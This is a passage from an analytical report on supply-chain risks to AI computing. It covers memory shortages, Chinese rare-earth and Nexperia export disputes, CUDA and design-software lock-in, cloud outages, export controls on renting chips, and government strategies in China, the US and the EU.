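They would spend 50% more in 2027, but about 9% less on everything except memory. This may be too pessimistic, because the chairman of at least one memory company expects prices to level off.

*DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect the leading makers' supply to shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters. This forecast is hard to reconcile with shipments, which were still rising in the third quarter. Perhaps the sources meant the supply available to smaller buyers.

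### Rare earths and Nexperia

China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and other components. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them. In October it announced much broader controls, which covered some foreign products containing Chinese rare earths and included case-by-case review of uses in advanced chips.

China suspended the October controls for a year after a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. On 9 November 2026 it extended the pause by only two months, to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). The April licences remain in force (Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026)). China has also paused, until 27 January, its ban on selling the chip metals gallium and germanium to the United States, though the ban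 still applies to military users (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)).

A two-month pause is of little use to a chip maker's planners, because even an accelerator whose die was made on the first day would not ship until after the pause ended.

Carmakers suffered the clearest damage from the rare-earth controls and the most damage in the Nexperia case. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes very cheap, simple chips. In September 2025 the Dutch government restricted Wingtech's control of the company on national security grounds. China responded in early October by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Before the dispute, about 70% of Nexperia's shipments came from one plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

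Honda had to halt or cut production at overseas factories. It put the cost of chip shortages at 150 billion yen, about $1 billion, and lowered its forecast for annual operating profit from 700 billion yen to 550 billion (Adnkronos' *Honda Lowers Full-Year Profit Forecast* (2025)). It also expected to sell 280,000 fewer cars, though Bloomberg's *Honda Cuts Outlook on Global Chip Shortage, Gloomy EV Demand* (2025) attributes part of the drop to weak demand in Asia.

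China soon allowed exports for civilian use, and the Dutch government suspended its order that November, but Nexperia stayed split. The Chinese side cannot get wafers from Nexperia's European factories, and the Dutch side cannot use the Chinese assembly plants. In November 2026 Nexperia sued Wingtech and others for $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). Wingtech, which had already sued in China, rejects the claims (Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026)).

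AI servers also contain large numbers of simple power chips. An operator who checked only where Nexperia made its wafers would have listed it as a European supplier and missed its dependence on Dongguan.

### Software that a supplier can withdraw

Most AI developers depend on NVIDIA's CUDA software, which is free but works only on NVIDIA's chips. Its licence forbids customers from decompiling the programs CUDA produces to translate them for another maker's chips.

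If NVIDIA stopped supplying a customer, the customer's installed copy of CUDA would keep working but would no longer get security fixes or support for new chips. NVIDIA's paid program for sharing a GPU among virtual machines, however, checks for a licence and slows down without one.

Moving to another chip is easiest for developers who use PyTorch, an open-source framework that also runs on rival accelerators. They still have to rewrite any code they tuned for CUDA, and the new chip's software may be immature. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, failed, and gone back to NVIDIA's for training.

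Chip designers similarly depend on design software. Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, sell roughly three quarters of it. In late May 2025 the US government told them they needed export licences to supply China, and Synopsys stopped sales and support there. The government lifted the restriction about five weeks later as part of a deal on rare earths. Chinese designers could keep using the tools they had until their software licences ran out, so the short ban did limited harm. A ban of a year or more would have been much worse, because designing for a new manufacturing process requires up-to-date tools and files.

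Nobody can withdraw an open-source program that a user has already copied. But the websites that distribute it must obey sanctions, and GitHub restricted developers in Iran and Syria in 2019. An operator can keep its own copy of everything it needs, but it must then find and fix security flaws itself if the original developers stop sharing their work.

### Cloud companies, outages and electricity

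Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 29%, 20% and 13% of the world's cloud infrastructure market in late 2025, a little over 60% in total. These shares give a concentration index of around 1,450, well below the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. The index is misleading here because it doesn't account for the possibility that many customers of one company depend on the same region or piece of software.

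On 20 October 2025 a fault in Amazon's Virginia region disrupted services around the world for about 15 hours. Two automated programs were updating the network addresses of a database service. One fell behind and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old list as out of date, which left the service with no addresses. Nine days later, a faulty configuration change at Microsoft took many of its services offline for hours.

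*AI Supply Chain*, from Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC), warns that cyber-attacks can harm many organisations at once where a few suppliers dominate a market. The Amazon outage shows that an accident can do the same.

State-run data centres are not necessarily safer. In September 2025 a battery fire in Daejeon, South Korea, shut down more than 600 government systems. One of the systems destroyed held 858 terabytes of officials' files and had no backup elsewhere.

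A website can often move to another region during an outage, but a company training a large model may need thousands of closely connected accelerators and is unlikely to find that many idle. New sites also take a long time to build. The International Energy Agency estimated in April 2025 that grid limits could delay about 20% of planned data-centre projects. It noted that a new transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies, and that waiting times for transformers had doubled in three years.

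Cloud companies can also cut off a customer for legal reasons. In July 2025 Microsoft, an American company, suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on the refiner. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, after Nayara went to court.

This worries even close allies of the United States. In 2026 a British parliamentary committee warned that even allies might not always supply Britain with the technology it needs, the University of Oxford reported. Oxford researchers had told members of parliament that the UK hosts a lot of computing capacity but does not control enough of it.

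### Limits on renting chips from abroad

American export controls have traditionally applied to shipping a chip, not to renting time on it. A Chinese company barred from buying an advanced GPU could therefore rent one in Malaysia. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let the Commerce Department control such rentals. The department's November 2026 licence rule for five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, is also meant to limit remote access.

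NVIDIA has reportedly told cloud operators abroad to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). This test is easy to apply, but it allows an operator to rent almost half its capacity to Chinese customers.

### What governments are trying to do

| | Aim, as supporters describe it | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
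| China | Technology that is "independent and controllable" | Support for Chinese chip makers; limits on buying foreign chips |
| United States | Keep the lead in AI and rely only on trusted partners | Export controls; factories at home; the Pax Silica partnership |
| European Union | "Technological sovereignty" within an open market | Chip subsidies; rules and contracts for cloud services |

### China's purchase limits

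In November 2025 Reuters reported that China had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed.

Private companies faced limits too. The United States allowed NVIDIA to sell the H200 to China if the chips passed through American territory, where the government collected a 25% tariff. China then licensed imports case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. The United States was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

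By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That is almost as much computing power as Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Chinese companies wanted the chips, but the main obstacle to importing them was their own government.

On 17 November NVIDIA's acting chief executive said the company would stop selling the H200 in China (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)), although the American approval still stood (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)). The decision cost NVIDIA little, since these sales had made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter (Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi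 meet* (2026)). The decision may not last, because Jensen Huang, who had helped broker the arrangement, returned as chief executive six days later.

China's policy has helped its chip industry. SMIC's sales rose 20% in one quarter of 2026, and James considers Chinese chips dominant in China. But Chinese accelerators generally use more electricity for the same work, and in 2025 some local governments cut data centres' power bills by up to half to make up for it.

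Some "domestic" chips also contained foreign parts. In October 2025 the research firm TechInsights found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in Huawei's Ascend 910C. Huawei could no longer buy these openly and was presumably using up old stock. China is giving up computing power now so that foreign governments will have less leverage over it later. The success of this strategy depends largely on how soon its factories can do without ASML's best machines.

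### American factories and Pax Silica

Export controls protect America's lead by denying chips to others, but they don't directly keep its own supply running. The United States has paid companies to build chip factories at home for that purpose. TSMC has promised to invest $165 billion in Arizona, and in October 2025 it made the first wafer there for NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs.

AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that chips from Arizona cost between 5% and 20% more than those from Taiwan. That is a modest premium for a second source. But the dies still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, and a large packaging plant in Arizona was not due to start production until 2028. Until then, an earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan could prevent American-made dies from being packaged into accelerators.

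The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the whole supply chain from minerals to AI models. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration, and India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in early 2026. Supporters say it will reduce "coercive dependencies", which mainly means dependence on China.

The group includes many of the right countries, but its non-binding declaration does not oblige members to share chips in a shortage. Membership also doesn't guarantee access to American chips. Singapore was a founding signatory, and eleven months later it was on the list of countries whose buyers need a licence.

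The United States and its allies also disagree about how tightly to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. A bill led by Senator Pete Ricketts would pressure allied countries to restrict these exports, and would impose American controls on their companies if they refused. Roll Call reports that the Dutch government objected on ASML's behalf. The bill may close gaps in the controls, but it would also give allied companies a reason to use fewer American parts.

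### European chips and clouds

The European Chips Act of 2023 set a goal of 20% of the world chip market by 2030. In April 2025, the EU's auditors concluded that the EU would almost certainly miss this goal, citing a Commission forecast of 11.7%, up from 9.8% in 2022. That July, Intel cancelled its planned factory in Magdeburg, the largest project.

The Act also lets the Commission require subsidised factories to prioritise important orders in a crisis. This could help hospitals or power companies get chips, but not if the missing production step takes place in Dongguan, China, where the Commission has no such power.

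For cloud services, the EU has relied mostly on regulation and its own purchasing. Its Data Act makes it easier for customers to switch providers and bans switching charges from January 2027. In October 2025 the Commission also published a scoring system for its own cloud contracts that gives supply-chain independence the largest weight, 20%. These measures cost less and take less time than building a chip factory. But European providers held only about 15% of their home market in 2025, and a European cloud that runs on NVIDIA GPUs still depends on American export policy.

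### Second suppliers and stockpiles

Large AI companies have tried to reduce their dependence on NVIDIA. OpenAI has ordered accelerators from AMD and designed its own with Broadcom, and Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as NVIDIA. Using several suppliers gives these companies more bargaining power and protects them from a flaw in one design. It protects them much less from a disaster that disrupts manufacturing, because TSMC makes nearly all of these chips and the same three companies supply their memory.

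Stockpiling works best for cheap parts. China blocked Nexperia's exports in early October 2025, and Honda expected normal production by 21 November, about seven weeks later. An extra two months' stock of chips priced at a few cents each would have cost Honda far less than 150 billion yen.

Accelerators are expensive and lose value when a better generation comes out, so few companies can afford to stockpile many. Memory was an exception in 2026, when buyers who had stocked up a year earlier saved a lot of money. But if every buyer hoards memory, the shortage gets worse.

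### The Oxford study

Companies can't find second sources for parts they don't know they depend on. The innovation company Plexal and Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC) studied this problem in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, published in March 2026. They surveyed 18 people from 13 organisations and held a workshop in September 2025 with 17 people from 10 organisations, including Microsoft, Cisco, Lloyds Banking Group and BAE Systems.

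Of the 18 people surveyed, 14 (78%) said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, and 5 (28%) said it had changed vendors because of problems with trust or compliance. The respondents were specialists invited to a workshop on the subject, some from the same organisation. Even if they had been a random sample, the true figure behind the 78% could plausibly be from 52% to 94%. The survey is reasonable evidence that the problem exists, but not of how common it is.

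Plexal and GCSCC divide the supply chain into five layers: hardware; computing infrastructure; the "AI core" of data, algorithms and models; deployment; and the connections to users and other software. They also describe "grey zones" where responsibility is unclear. For example, a company that rents a model over the internet usually cannot see which data, servers or suppliers the model depends on.

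The layers would be a good starting point for an operator mapping its dependencies, but the study is much stronger on tampering than on continuity. It lists service outages and restricted market access among the risks, but has no method for measuring stocks, replacement times or the chance of an export ban. None of the organisations was primarily a chip maker, which may help explain this gap.

### When a secure supply means less secure chips

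Plexal and GCSCC also warn that dependence on "restricted or unverified chip supply" could let compromised devices bypass attestation, but they do not explain how. A fake GPU could not pass NVIDIA's attestation without a genuine key. More likely dangers are an altered server containing a genuine GPU, or a buyer that skips the checks because it is so short of chips.

Shortages make both more likely. Chinese buyers have paid large mark-ups for restricted chips from unofficial sellers, and Reuters found in 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing banned NVIDIA GPUs. The owner of a repaired GPU has no manufacturer's record to check the work against, even if the repairer is honest. The memory shortage could create a similar problem by encouraging operators to buy second-hand modules. BadRAM showed that an altered memory module could defeat the protection of a confidential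 virtual machine.

In October 2025, Nexperia's Dutch headquarters told customers it could no longer guarantee the quality or authenticity of chips from its Chinese plant. Carmakers had to choose between using chips that the headquarters would not vouch for and stopping their production lines.

A domestic chip may also have weaker security. A Chinese operator that replaced H100s with a local accelerator would no longer depend on American licences, but it could lose secure boot and a trusted execution environment. China's standard for such chips only recommends these features, both of which the H100 has. The operator should ask for both in the contract. An operator whose main fear is an American order to disable its chips might still be better off with the local accelerator.

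Strict verification can interrupt service. An NVIDIA customer's verifier may check with an NVIDIA service whether the GPU's certificates are still valid. If the customer lost access to that service, its key-release system might not unlock its model. Saving recent responses would avoid this, but the customer would not learn of keys revoked after they were saved.

### Whether interdependence deters cut-offs

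Some people argue that the best protection is for each side to need the other. China needs American design tools and Dutch chipmaking machines, and the West needs Chinese rare earths, so neither can cut off the other without hurting itself. Taiwanese commentators have long argued, similarly, that the world's need for TSMC's chips discourages an attack on the island, an idea known as the "silicon shield". American officials have also defended chip sales to China as a way to keep its developers dependent on American technology.

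The events of 2025 partly support this. The United States lifted its ban on design tools after about five weeks in return for rare earths, and China suspended its October controls about a month after announcing them. Neither side seems to have wanted a long, complete break.

But both governments cut off supplies first and negotiated afterwards. Honda lost production because of a dispute that neither it nor Japan was party to. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued in 2019 that interdependence is rarely equal, and that states controlling a central point in a network can use that control as a weapon. Singapore or Britain, for example, could do little to retaliate if the United States refused them GPUs.

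This kind of deterrence also weakens each time someone uses it. Nexperia's Chinese arm found local wafer suppliers after the split and expected its three main product lines to be fully independent of Europe by the end of 2026. If it succeeds, the Dutch side will lose its main means of pressure. China is limiting the H200 for the same purpose, to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers.

Interdependence probably makes a long, total cut-off less likely. It does not prevent short ones or protect against earthquakes, software faults or an unplanned memory shortage.
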